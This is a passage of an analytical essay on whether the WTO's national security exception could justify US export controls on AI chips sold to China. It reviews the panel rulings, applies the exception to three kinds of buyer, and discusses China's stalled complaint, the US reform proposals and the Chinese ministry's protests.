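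The drafting history gives each side some support, but the structural argument is hard to rebut, and every WTO panel to rule on the exception has accepted it. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho et al., 2024) also concludes that neither state practice nor the case law supports an entirely self-judging reading. Some scholars, such as the trade lawyer Raj Bhala, have sided with the United States.

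China set out its view in 2019, when it took part as a third party in a case between Ukraine and Russia. It argued that a panel may review a security claim and that the government making the claim must act in good faith. But it urged "extreme caution", Jaffe reports, and spoke of a member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. The United States told the same panel that the panel had jurisdiction but no legal criteria for judging such interests. China was therefore closer than the United States to the position that panels later adopted, but it also endorsed much of the deference that now makes the US controls hard to attack.

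### Five cases, 1949 to 2022

In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required export licences for some destinations but not for others. The Czechoslovak delegate argued that the exception covered war material and supplies for military establishments, whereas the Americans were restricting anything that might add to a country's military potential. "Practically everything may be a possible element of war potential", he said. The American delegate replied that officials examined each application separately. For example, an exporter had declared that some ball bearings were for farm machinery, but experts concluded from their size, type and precision that they were for aircraft or other military uses. The American delegate refused to name the goods that Washington thought most strategic, because doing so would harm US security.

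The other GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with only Czechoslovakia voting for it. No later decision has involved facts closer to those of the chip dispute. But it is a poor precedent, because governments decided it by vote early in the Cold War and gave almost no reasons. The ball-bearing case was also narrower than the chip controls, because officials had examined a particular shipment and found signs of a military buyer.

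The next ruling came seventy years later, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. After their conflict began in 2014, Russia restricted road and rail shipments of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia argued that the panel had no power to hear the case. In April 2019 the panel held that it had that power. It decided for itself that an emergency existed, without asking who was to blame. It found Russia's vague account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory", accepted that the restrictions could plausibly protect them, and ruled for Russia. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls this the first discussion of the exception in a WTO report.

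Saudi Arabia's use of the exception only partly succeeded in June 2020. It had cut diplomatic and economic relations with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism, and a broadcaster in Saudi Arabia was pirating a Qatari network's television channels. Qatar sued under the intellectual property agreement. The panel agreed that there was an emergency and excused the Saudi measures that kept Qataris from hiring local lawyers to defend their rights, since these fitted a policy of ending contact with Qatar. But it did not excuse the refusal to prosecute the pirates, because it saw no plausible connection between that refusal and protecting Saudis from terrorism. The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

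The United States lost twice in December 2022. The first rulings, on 9 December, concerned its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each complained about. The panels found that the tariffs broke GATT and that the United States had not imposed them in time of war or other emergency, as Third World Network reported. They did not consider a general concern about metal for the armed forces and critical infrastructure enough.

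The second ruling came on 21 December. In 2020 the United States had decided that Hong Kong was no longer sufficiently autonomous from China, and had begun to require the label "China" on Hong Kong's goods. The panel held that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity" and amount to a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in international relations, and found that American concern about human rights in Hong Kong did not meet that standard. It repeated that the exception's branches "are subject to review by a panel" (WTO 2022). The United States appealed all the December rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which was unable to hear appeals.

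### The test the panels apply

WTO panels are not bound by each other's decisions, but these rulings are consistent enough to show what the United States would probably have to prove. Since 2020 panels have first decided whether the measure breaks an ordinary rule. If it does, they go through three steps:

1. **The circumstance.** The government must rely on a particular branch and show that the facts fit it. The panel decides this point for itself.
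2. **The interest.** The government states which essential security interest it is protecting. The 2019 panel defined such interests as protecting territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. A government has wide discretion here, but it must act in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security one. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
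3. **The link.** The measure must be a plausible way to protect that interest. The panel does not ask whether it has worked.

Most of the difficulty for the United States is in the first step, and the second and third should be fairly easy. Jaffe notes that no panel has yet rejected a government's stated interest as insufficient, and keeping powerful chips from China is a plausible way to slow its military. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, complain that Article XXI determines when a member may act but not how, which favours a government with sweeping controls.

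That step is also tactically awkward for the United States. In the Hong Kong case, its lawyers at first declined to choose a branch because they thought the whole paragraph was beyond review. They eventually conceded that their evidence might relate "most naturally" to an emergency, and the panel judged the case on that basis. A similar concession in the chip dispute would lead them to the emergency branch, which is the weaker one for them. To use the better one, they would probably have to argue for it openly before a panel whose right to decide they deny.

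To get around this, Maruyama, a former general counsel of USTR, and Alan Wolff (2023) propose that panels stop judging security claims and that any member that loses trade be allowed to retaliate immediately. The United States would get the freedom it wants to invoke national security, but each use would expose it to retaliation.

### Why an emergency is hard to show

When the controls began in October 2022, China and the United States had embassies in each other's capitals and traded close to $700 billion in goods a year. The best evidence of an emergency was probably the tension over Taiwan. That August, China had held large military exercises around the island and suspended some of its military talks with Washington. The tension was serious, but relations were far from broken, and Saudi Arabia had gone much further when it cut ties with Qatar. Later events have made it even harder to claim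 an emergency. The United States has since agreed to a trade truce with China and licensed sales of the H200, and Trump was in Shenzhen with Xi on the day the remote-access rule took effect.

Kim (2025), writing mainly about American subsidies for chip factories, reads the panels even more strictly, as limiting the exception to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations. This reading is too narrow for Article XXI as a whole because it omits the first two branches. Even for emergencies, it is stricter than the Hong Kong panel, which would have accepted a near-breakdown in relations.

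Others think the panel was already too strict. *If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023), a post on a trade law blog, objects that a test based on breakdown ties the exception to a single moment and neglects how a situation develops. This criticism has some force for China and the United States, whose rivalry has grown slowly. A government that expects a war in ten years may have good reason to act now. But if a long rivalry counted as an emergency, two large powers could suspend trade law between themselves for decades, and the negotiators of 1947 are unlikely to have intended that.

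### Goods that supply a military establishment

Branch (ii) suits the United States better because it applies in peacetime. The Hong Kong panel observed that the first two branches concern areas of action and do not depend on how grave the situation is. But no panel has applied branch (ii), so its limits have to be inferred from its wording and history.

The branch has two halves, and most of the controlled chips probably fall under the second. Ikeda reads "implements of war" in the first half as things designed or mainly used for war, so a chip built to a military specification would qualify regardless of who bought it. Nvidia designs the H200 for commercial data centres, so it counts as one of the "other goods" in the second half, and the United States must show that the purpose of the trade is to supply a military. Svetlicinii and Su do not find Ikeda's distinction in the treaty's text,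 but they also expect dual-use goods to fall mostly under the second half.

They call the requirement a "purpose test". The government must have had reason to believe, when it imposed the restriction, that the trade was meant to supply a military. It is not enough that a military could use the goods, or that some might reach one by accident. The test excludes one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's main justifications, limiting police surveillance, because that aim is unrelated to military supply unless the armed forces are committing the abuses. The United States would have to defend it elsewhere, perhaps under GATT's general exceptions.

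Harold Neff of the US War Department drafted the words "directly or indirectly" in 1947. Other American officials feared that foreign governments would abuse the phrase, and the delegation voted it down. Australia then raised the case of its prewar ban on iron ore exports to Japan, which it had imposed because it believed that the Japanese military would use the metal. The ore would have gone to ordinary smelters first, and the Australian delegate doubted that anyone could call a smelter a military establishment. He proposed an exception for export bans that a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The American delegate objected that a country could "restrict almost anything in the world on that ground", and Canada and Norway were also worried. The negotiators restored Neff's words instead.

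The iron ore example helps the United States because it shows that the branch can cover a raw material, a civilian buyer and a war that has not started. But the comparison with chips is imperfect. By 1939 the Japanese army and navy were due to receive about 1.43 million tons of steel, more than the roughly 1.27 million tons due to all general civilian users. No comparable figures exist for AI chips in China, though internet companies are clearly the main buyers. The negotiators also refused to let a government restrict trade merely because it had long-term defence plans.

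Under Ikeda's proposed test for the second half of the branch, a panel would ask how likely the restricted goods were to reach a military. It would start from what the government believed at the time, inferring that belief from the design of the measure rather than from what its lawyers say later. A lower likelihood could be enough if the goods are militarily sensitive, especially if they have few civilian uses, or if there is military tension between the countries. Ikeda suggests that a high-level supercomputer is sensitive enough to justify control even when it probably won't reach an army.

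The test is more useful than the treaty text alone because it gives a panel something to measure. For AI chips, however, its factors conflict. Large clusters of the chips are militarily sensitive, and there is considerable tension over Taiwan. But the same chips have enormous civilian uses, which Ikeda would count against a loose standard.

### Three buyers

Suppose a Chinese military research institute orders H200s. Branch (ii) covers the sale almost word for word. The H200 is a commercial product, but the second half of the branch covers even soldiers' shoes. The United States has a plain interest in not equipping a possible enemy, and refusing the sale protects that interest. The same applies to a trading company that regularly buys for the institute, because it supplies the military indirectly. Svetlicinii and Su give a real case of this kind from October 2023, when the Bureau added 42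 Chinese companies to the Entity List for supplying American-origin integrated circuits to Russia's defence industry. They accept that branch (ii) would justify the listings if the Bureau had the evidence.

A commercial cloud company in Shanghai that rents computing power to banks, shops and app developers might order the same chip. Ikeda gives two examples from opposite ends of the range. If a chip buyer is a wholesaler that often deals with a military factory, a government may assume that the wholesaler's orders could end up there. If the buyer is a local data centre for Netflix, a refusal is unlikely to relate to military supply. A large Chinese cloud company is somewhere between the two, and much depends on who its customers are.

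The United States could cite China's policy of military-civil fusion as general evidence, but that shows only that a military might use the company's chips, which is not enough under the purpose test. Specific evidence would be better. Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban, and infers that the controls probably satisfy the second half of branch (ii). That inference seems too quick, because the report shows that diversion happens, but not that it is likely when an ordinary cloud company buys chips.

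How the Bureau decides licence applications also matters. Svetlicinii and Su would apply the purpose test in two stages. A government could put a product on its control list by showing that it has possible military uses, but to refuse a licence it would need reason to think that the particular shipment was meant for a military. The Bureau's presumption of denial instead makes refusal the default. Its case-by-case review of H200 sales since January 2026 is much closer to what branch (ii) seems to require.

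Cloud computing raises a further problem that the negotiators of 1947 could not have foreseen. Australia's iron ore would have reached the Japanese military as ships and shells, but a chip in a cloud company's data centre stays there, and a military customer receives only the results of its calculations. The United States could argue that the company buys chips to supply computing power, and that supplying a military with computing power still counts. This is a reasonable reading of "indirectly", but no panel has considered it.

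The rules on evidence might still let the United States win here. Under paragraph (a) of Article XXI, a member need not provide information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Bureau could therefore say that it had intelligence about the cloud company and decline to produce it. Svetlicinii and Su expect that panels would rely on public information and might accept proof that the product has military uses, without proof about the buyer. *Dual-Use Items and the WTO*, a later article in the Journal of World Trade, proposes a standard of proof for this branch, but no panel has adopted one. The United States would probably win on the cloud company if a panel accepted this weaker proof, but if the panel insisted on real evidence of purpose, the United States would probably lose on any refusal that rested on the presumption alone.

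The third chip goes to a Malaysian data centre that rents computing power to a Chinese company. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, the exporter needs an American licence if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above the rule's threshold. Malaysia would be a more natural complainant than China, because the chip is an export to Malaysia, but the United States would still have to rely on the same national-security exception.

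Here the connection to a military is weaker. The chip belongs to a Malaysian operator and never enters China, its user is a private company, and any military benefit depends on what that company does with the results. The rule applies because of where the customer has its headquarters, whether or not it has military ties. The Bureau's earlier guidance would also be awkward for the United States, since for years it did not treat remote computing as an export. The United States would reply that branch (ii) covers indirect supply, that a cluster above the threshold is sensitive in the same way as a supercomputer, and that requiring a licence is milder than a ban. Ikeda agrees that a government needs less justification to inspect a sale than to prohibit it. But for H200s the presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so in practice an inspection may simply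 end in refusal.

The same rule covers Malaysian buyers with no Chinese customers, because of the risk of diversion. That risk could justify an inspection if the evidence is good. The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent is harder to defend. Washington can punish its own companies more easily, so there may be a security reason to trust them. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their Malaysian competitors, and a panel looking for a disguised trade interest would examine that advantage first. Of the three sales, the exception is least likely to excuse the Malaysian one.

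Jaffe does not distinguish between buyers in this way, and rates the American defence's chances as "somewhere between likely and a close call". That is a fair estimate for the controls as a whole, though perhaps slightly generous to the United States if a panel took the word "purpose" seriously. But a panel could excuse some of the controls and condemn others, as the panel in the Saudi case did with measures adopted in the same quarrel.

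### Does a wish for leadership defeat good faith?

China's main argument against the exception is that the United States is using export controls to preserve its "leadership". As evidence, it can cite Jake Sullivan's 2022 speech and, more recently, the Bureau's reference to "technological superiority" in the H200 rule.

If this is an argument about good faith, it will probably fail. The 2019 panel's example of bad faith was a government that relabels its trade interests as security interests. To show that the controls fit that description, China would have to prove that American officials do not really believe in the military danger. But officials have cited that danger from the start, and a lead in computing can be a military advantage as well as a commercial one. In December 2024 a senior Commerce Department official again described the purpose as impeding China's "military modernization"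 and weapons programmes. The United States formally replies that such motives are not for a panel to examine. If a panel did examine them, it would find security reasons cited almost throughout the record.

Mixed motives do not rule out the exception either. Ikeda argues that a measure may serve both security and trade, as long as the government has not distorted its design to gain the trade benefit. It is harder to say whether slowing another country's whole economy can be a security measure, given that military power depends on economic power. Ikeda points out that the panels have not answered this question. China is also in a weak position to demand a strict answer, because it told the 2019 panel that members have sole discretion over their security interests, and it defends its own export controls on security grounds.

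China would do better to make the same point about branch (ii). It could then accept that American officials are sincere and argue only that preserving a general lead is not stopping military supplies. The negotiators of 1947 refused to allow export bans for long-term defence plans, and keeping as far ahead as possible in computing looks very much like such a plan. Ikeda similarly concludes that a measure that simply aims to damage another country's commerce, with little connection to military supply, would fail branch (ii) even if the motive were purely security.

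The Bureau could answer that it controls only the most powerful chips, which are also the most useful to a military. That reply is good for chips in general but less convincing for the conditions on the H200, because the Bureau justified some of them by the need to keep China's total computing capability below America's. A cap on shipments limits China's computing power whether or not any of it reaches the armed forces.

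### Selling licences for a share of the revenue

The US government's share of Nvidia's sales in China, 15% for the H20 and 25% for the H200, appears to weaken a security defense, because a payment to the US Treasury does not reduce any danger from China having the chips. If the chips are safe enough to sell, the United States would need to explain why it refused to allow their sale earlier.

The United States has a reasonable answer to the second point. A government may decide that a chip matters less once better ones exist, or that some sales are worth allowing because they keep Chinese buyers dependent on American products. Changing its mind does not prove that it was insincere before. The exception also lets members protect themselves less than they could. Several conditions on H200 sales, such as laboratory testing and checks on remote users, have an obvious security purpose.

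The payment has no connection to security, and the connection is at best ambiguous for the condition that sales to China may not delay orders from American customers. Under Ikeda's approach, a panel would ask whether the government had shaped the measure for commercial gain, and these two terms would be the obvious evidence. They would not necessarily discredit the whole system of controls. The steel panels rejected the American defence because they found no emergency, and they did not fault the connection between the tariffs and security.

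The payment is harder to defend when considered separately. It probably breaks the most-favoured-nation rule, so the United States would need Article XXI to excuse both the payment and the licence. A panel could accept that refusing chips to a Chinese buyer protects American security but find it implausible that collecting a quarter of the price does.

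## Why has China not asked for a ruling, and what could one deliver?

China's complaint has not moved past consultations. China has been able to request a panel since early 2023, but Jaffe reports that the dispute had not reached one, and there is no sign that China has asked since. Its last filing appears to be the addendum of 10 January 2025, which Taiwan's WTO Center lists among WTO documents. WTO rules set no deadline for requesting a panel, so China can leave the case open indefinitely.

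### How a complainant gets a ruling

The United States could delay a panel but not prevent one. A complainant requests a panel from the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members. The other side can block the first request, but the second succeeds unless every member, including the complainant, opposes it. In January 2026, for example, India blocked China's request for a panel on Indian support for carmakers and battery producers. China asked again on 24 February and got its panel, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), a Shanghai university's copy of the WTO's meeting summary.

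If a panel finds a breach and nobody appeals, the losing government must change its measure within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, up to the value of the trade it is losing. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the December 19, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) records that the European Union had reached this point with the United States in a dispute over duties on Spanish olives. The United States had not appealed the original ruling.

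An appeal into the void stops this process at the start, because members may not adopt a panel's report until the appeal is over. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked, for the 102nd time, a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, although 132 members supported it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that are not in the treaties, and said it had identified 56 examples.

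Other governments have learned to take advantage of the WTO's lack of a working Appellate Body. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, counts more than thirty panel reports that governments have appealed even though the body cannot hear the appeals. Developing countries filed more than half of them. One was China's 2023 appeal of a ruling against the tariffs it had imposed in retaliation for American tariffs on steel.

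A ruling on chips would probably not change US policy, judging by the December 2022 rulings on steel tariffs and Hong Kong labels. The United States said those rulings would not lead it to remove the steel tariffs, and Trump raised them to 50% in June 2025. The Hong Kong case was still on the Dispute Settlement Body's agenda two years after the American appeal, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Members Consider China's Request for Panel to Examine Electric Vehicle Measures* (2025). In 2020, a panel had upheld China's complaint about US duties on Chinese goods that AFP's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020) valued at about $250 billion. The United States appealed that ruling too, and the Biden administration kept the duties.

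### The cases China did press

Even so, China has kept asking for rulings against the United States. In March 2024 it complained to the WTO about the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidised clean energy. The law gave renewable energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used American steel and enough American-made components. The WTO set up a panel for the case, DS623, on 23 September 2024, and twenty-four other members reserved the right to take part.

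China won its WTO case against US clean energy subsidies on 30 January 2026. The United States did not dispute that the bonuses broke the rules. It argued only that they protected public morals, by which it meant American objections to unfair competition. The panel found that ministers and senators had defended the law as good for energy security, supply chains and manufacturing, never in moral terms. It recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed on 23 February, and the report came off the agenda for adoption.

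Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, who thought the United States had more plausible defences available, such as the conservation of natural resources. Tucker says it did not use them because the Trump administration did not want to defend Biden's climate policy. Naidu adds that a government has little need for a good defence when it can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals.

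The case also came close to testing the security exception. China had challenged a second credit, for electric cars, because it excluded cars with parts from a "foreign entity of concern", a category that covers many Chinese suppliers. USTR called this exclusion "expressly a matter of U.S. national security" and invoked Article XXI. China dropped the claim in October 2025 after Congress had ended the credit, so the panel never ruled on it. Still, China had been willing to litigate an American security claim, as it was over steel.

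China's dispute with Türkiye has gone better. In July 2026 a panel upheld China's complaint about Türkiye's extra tariffs and import licences on Chinese electric and other vehicles, according to the Commerce Ministry (Xinhua, *China welcomes WTO ruling against Türkiye's vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Türkiye has not appealed, and the two governments have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone adopting the report, most recently until 17 December 2026, while they negotiate. A ruling seems more useful against a government that wants a settlement.

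### Why China may be holding back

China does not appear to have explained why it has stopped at consultations, so any account of its reasons is inference. The obvious reason is that the United States would appeal and nothing would change, which makes a ruling on chips less valuable. But that does not explain why China treated the tax credits differently, since it spent almost two years on that case despite the same obstacle.

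A better explanation is that China might lose. Its case over the tax credits was close to a certain win, but the part of the security exception that covers military supply is untested. If a panel accepted general evidence that Chinese companies pass chips to the armed forces, the United States would gain its first legal endorsement for the controls, and Japan and the Netherlands could cite the same reasoning to defend theirs. China could block the report's adoption by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, but the report would already be public. China would also look inconsistent, since it complained when the United States did this over the tax credits.

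Winning could also hurt China, because it requires licences for its own exports of rare earths and other materials. If a panel held that discretionary export licences break Article XI, and that a government needs real evidence about a buyer before it can refuse a licence on security grounds, other countries could use that ruling against China.

China would also find such a ruling harder to escape than the United States would. China, the European Union, Japan and other members have joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. The United States has not joined. If the European Union or Japan sued China over rare earths and won, China could appeal only to the arbitrators, whose decision would bind it. A strict reading of the security exception could therefore hurt China more than the United States, even if China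 had asked for the ruling.

This explanation fits the pattern of China's cases best. Steel tariffs restrict imports and tax credits are subsidies, so rulings on them had little bearing on export licences. The explanation fits the first months of 2023 less well, because China's own controls were narrower then. China already risked losing a case at that point, and the two reasons probably reinforced each other.

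An open case may also be useful in bargaining. It takes almost no effort to maintain, and China could offer to withdraw it as part of a wider deal, as South Korea did with its case against Japan. But Washington would probably not concede much for the withdrawal of a case it does not fear. By waiting, China mainly keeps the option to ask for a panel later, for instance if the trade truce ends in January 2027 without a replacement.

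Finally, China may not want to put more strain on the WTO. Jaffe argues that a ruling either way would probably drive the United States, China or both further from the organisation. China presents itself as the WTO's defender and has more use for it than the Trump administration does. This can't be the whole reason, because China has sued over other policies that mattered to Washington, though few mattered as much as chips.

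### What a win would bring

If a panel ruled for China, Chinese officials could cite an independent tribunal's finding when they accuse the United States of overstretching national security. The Commerce Ministry made immediate use of the tax-credit ruling. It praised the panel as objective and impartial and called China a firm defender of WTO rules, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO panel ruling in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026).

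The finding might be more useful to other governments than to China. Malaysia and Brazil, whose companies now need American permission to buy advanced chips, could use the panel's reasoning in their own complaints. Governments under American pressure to adopt matching controls would have another argument for refusing. But China could not count on other governments' support, because members that join a case as third parties may argue for either side, and several of the most important chip-producing members are US allies with their own export controls. If the ruling were mixed, China and the United States would each cite the parts that favored them.

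A win would give China better grounds for retaliation but not the right to retaliate. The WTO can authorise retaliation only after members have adopted a ruling, and its rules forbid governments to act on their own judgment before then. Some governments have decided not to wait, including the European Union, which in 2021 gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. China could do the same and cite the panel's report. As Naidu points out, it is one of very few developing countries with a large enough market to make retaliation hurt. But China already takes countermeasures against US restrictions without any ruling, so a win would mainly help it justify them.

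A ruling would not get China the chips. Even if WTO members adopted the report, the United States could keep the controls and accept retaliation. The WTO does not normally award compensation for past losses, and it cannot order Nvidia to sell anything. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking machines would also remain, since China has sued only the United States. Trump made the concessions China has received on the H20 and H200, and China's control of rare earths probably did more to bring them about than its WTO filings.

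### The American plan to take security out of the WTO

The United States wants to rule out cases like this one altogether. It took the same view of a dispute between two of its allies. When South Korea asked for a panel on Japan's export controls, the United States said that security measures were unsuitable for the WTO to adjudicate and urged the two countries to settle elsewhere, according to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*.

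In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed that members adopt this view as the official reading of the security exception. In return, a country that lost trade because of a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, arguing that the measure had deprived it of benefits it could reasonably have expected, whether or not the measure broke a rule. The winner of such a complaint can seek compensation, but the other government may keep the measure. China might therefore have been compensated for lost trade, but it would not have received a judgment on whether the controls were lawful.

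The Trump administration went further, arguing in USTR's *On WTO Reform* (2025) that the WTO "has no competence on security matters, including economic security". In March 2026, the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed making the exception entirely self-judging, so that a panel would simply note that a government had invoked it. China's best argument, that most chip sales do not supply a military, would then be irrelevant. A blog post, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), raises the question of whether the offer of non-violation complaints still stands, since the new paper's security section does not mention it.

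Naidu warns that the proposal is more feasible than it looks, because three-quarters of the members, about 125 of 166, can adopt an official interpretation without unanimous consent. The votes would be hard to find, however. Even if every member outside the group of 132 that wants to revive the Appellate Body voted with the United States, the proposal would still need about 90 votes from inside the group. Members have never used this power and decide almost everything by consensus. The treaty also forbids using an interpretation to get around the rules for amendments, and critics would say that this one rewrites the exception. China would certainly resist, since it proposed in 2019 that the WTO tighten its rules against abuse of the exception.

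Talks on reform have so far produced little. When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, export restrictions and the overlap between trade and security "barely featured", according to the Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank. The ministers failed to agree even on a plan for further talks, because the United States would not endorse one without a deal on electronic commerce. The WTO's General Council also ended a two-day meeting in the autumn without any decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

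Making WTO panel reports final could matter more to China's case. Members held an information session on this and other topics on 27 October 2026. The change would stop a losing party from blocking a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. A panel's decision on the chip controls would then bind the United States, giving China a much stronger reason to ask for one. But changing the dispute rules requires consensus, and the United States is unlikely to agree unless the change excludes security measures.

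## What do the Commerce Ministry's protests argue, and what have they changed?

While the WTO case has stalled, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) has kept objecting to the controls in public. Usually a spokesperson gives a short statement in answer to a question about a new US measure, within a day or so of its release. The Foreign Ministry makes similar points at its press briefings. Most of the wording is the same each time, so changes are notable, especially changes in what China threatens to do.

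| Date | US step | What the ministry stressed | What it threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2022 | First chip rule | "Scientific and technological hegemony" and losses for US exporters | Nothing |
| 18 October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips | Abuse of the idea of national security, "unilateral bullying" | "Necessary measures" |
| 2 December 2024 | More controls on equipment and memory, 136 Chinese organisations added to the Entity List | Interference in China's trade with third countries | "Necessary measures" |
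| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, dividing countries into tiers | US industry's own objections, breach of multilateral trade rules | "Necessary measures" |
| 19 and 21 May 2025 | Guidance on Huawei's AI chips | Breach of the Geneva trade talks, other countries' right to develop chips | "Resolute actions", then legal liability for anyone who helps carry out the guidance |
| 4 June 2026 | A move to close "regulatory loopholes" | Discrimination, harm to Chinese companies | Nothing |
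| 17 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Breach of what Xi and Trump had agreed | "Countermeasures" |

The first statement was almost conciliatory in places. According to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022), the ministry welcomed the removal of nine Chinese organisations from the US "unverified list", which names foreign firms whose use of American goods US officials have been unable to check. A year later, it promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023). That phrase didn't commit China to any specific action, but in December 2024 the government immediately stopped exports of several minerals used in chips to the United States, as China Policy noted.

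In November 2026, the Commerce Ministry promised "countermeasures" if the United States should "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times. The Foreign Ministry, speaking the same day, kept to the less definite "necessary measures" in Xinhua's account. The wording seems to depend on the state of relations as much as on the US measure, and the threats have not simply grown with each new rule. In June 2026, during the trade truce, the Commerce Ministry only urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

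### The charges and the American replies

The ministry most often accuses the United States of overstretching national security by labelling ordinary commerce a security matter in order to restrict it. It has done so even before seeing a rule. On 28 November 2024, spokesperson He Yadong repeated the accusation when a journalist asked about a report that Washington might soon list as many as 200 Chinese chip companies (MOFCOM, 2024).

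The United States replies that the controls are narrow. For example, the October 2023 rules required only a notification for a small number of high-end gaming chips, so that officials could watch for misuse without stopping the trade. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote, in the summary it released with those rules, that they kept the "stringent PRC-wide licensing requirements" of 2022 (BIS, 2023). The controls cover a fairly narrow range of products but a very broad range of buyers, and China objects mostly to the range of buyers.

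The United States doesn't deny that it treats China differently. It argues that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes Chinese buyers riskier, and that other countries under a US arms embargo face similar licensing rules. This is a reasonable answer to discrimination as a political charge, but in trade law it is only a reason to invoke the security exception.

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction became more prominent in December 2024, when the Bureau added new foreign direct product rules. Global Times' *US talks one way and acts another* (2024) reports that the ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and third countries, and called this economic coercion. Washington replies that it is regulating goods made with American technology, which would otherwise reach China through other countries.

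The reply was least persuasive in May 2025, because the chips in question were Chinese. The Bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" might violate US export rules. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on American machines, without the necessary licence, so anyone who used them would be handling unlawful goods. The ministry objected that the United States was trying to control how Chinese firms used domestic chips inside China, as CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025) reports. It also said the guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK (2025).

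China also says in nearly every statement that the controls damage supply chains and hurt American companies. The American industry offers some support for this. In October 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents nearly all US chipmakers by revenue, criticised "overly broad, unilateral controls" and warned that they would push foreign customers towards other suppliers, as China Daily (2023) reported. Global Times also cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that US chip companies could lose 37% of their revenue, but that estimate assumed a complete ban on sales to China, which the United States has never imposed.

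Chinese commentary is inconsistent about how much the controls harm China. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua claims that Chinese network operators and some computing centres already use almost entirely domestic chips. If that were true more generally, the controls would be a nuisance rather than a serious obstacle to China's development. The ministry made both arguments in May 2025, saying that the restrictions suppress Chinese companies but also that "tripping others up won't make you run faster". A policy can do damage and still fail, but China weakens its claim of injury the more it says it has overcome the controls.

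The newest charge is that the United States has broken its word. The ministry first made it over the Huawei guidance, which came out just after the Geneva talks and which the ministry said seriously violated what the two sides had agreed. In Geneva, the United States agreed to cut its tariffs on China from 145% to 30%, and China agreed to cut its own to 10% (Fortune, 2025). The joint statement also covered China's countermeasures, but it did not restrict American chip controls.

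The ministry's protest against the remote-access rule has the same difficulty. In November 2026 the ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" of the two leaders, but did not identify a promise that the rule broke. Its own list of what the United States agreed to in October 2025, published after talks in Kuala Lumpur, contains one commitment on export controls, to suspend the rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms. A few days after that deal, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the United States was not interested in selling China its most advanced chips, Nvidia's Blackwell series, according to Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal* (2025). Washington evidently did not think the deal covered such chips.

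China could argue more modestly that a truce implies no major new restrictions while it lasts. Either way, accusing Washington of breaking a bargain gives China a reason to withdraw its own concessions, whereas a claim that the controls break WTO rules leads to a panel and then an appeal that nobody will hear.

### Protests inside the WTO

China also took its complaints to the WTO's regular committees, where members can question each other's policies but cannot rule on them. It raised the first chip rule in the Committee on Market Access on 19 October 2022, twelve days after the rule appeared. According to Kanth (2022), in *WTO*, China said the controls were "suspected of violating" the most-favoured-nation rule and the ban on quantitative restrictions. These were also the two main claims in the formal complaint it filed that December.

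China had gone further in the same committee in 2019, when it said that earlier US sanctions broke both rules and did not satisfy the security exception. So when China left that last argument out of its original complaint in 2022, it was probably making a choice about how to begin the case.

In April 2023 China demanded that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands notify the WTO of their agreement on chipmaking equipment and the measures that followed, and asked the organisation to supervise them more closely, Space Daily reported. The request was sensible because the three governments had not published the agreement, and notification would have obliged them to say what they were restricting and on what legal grounds. But the WTO's committee system cannot enforce such a demand, and the Japanese and Dutch licence requirements took effect later that year as planned.

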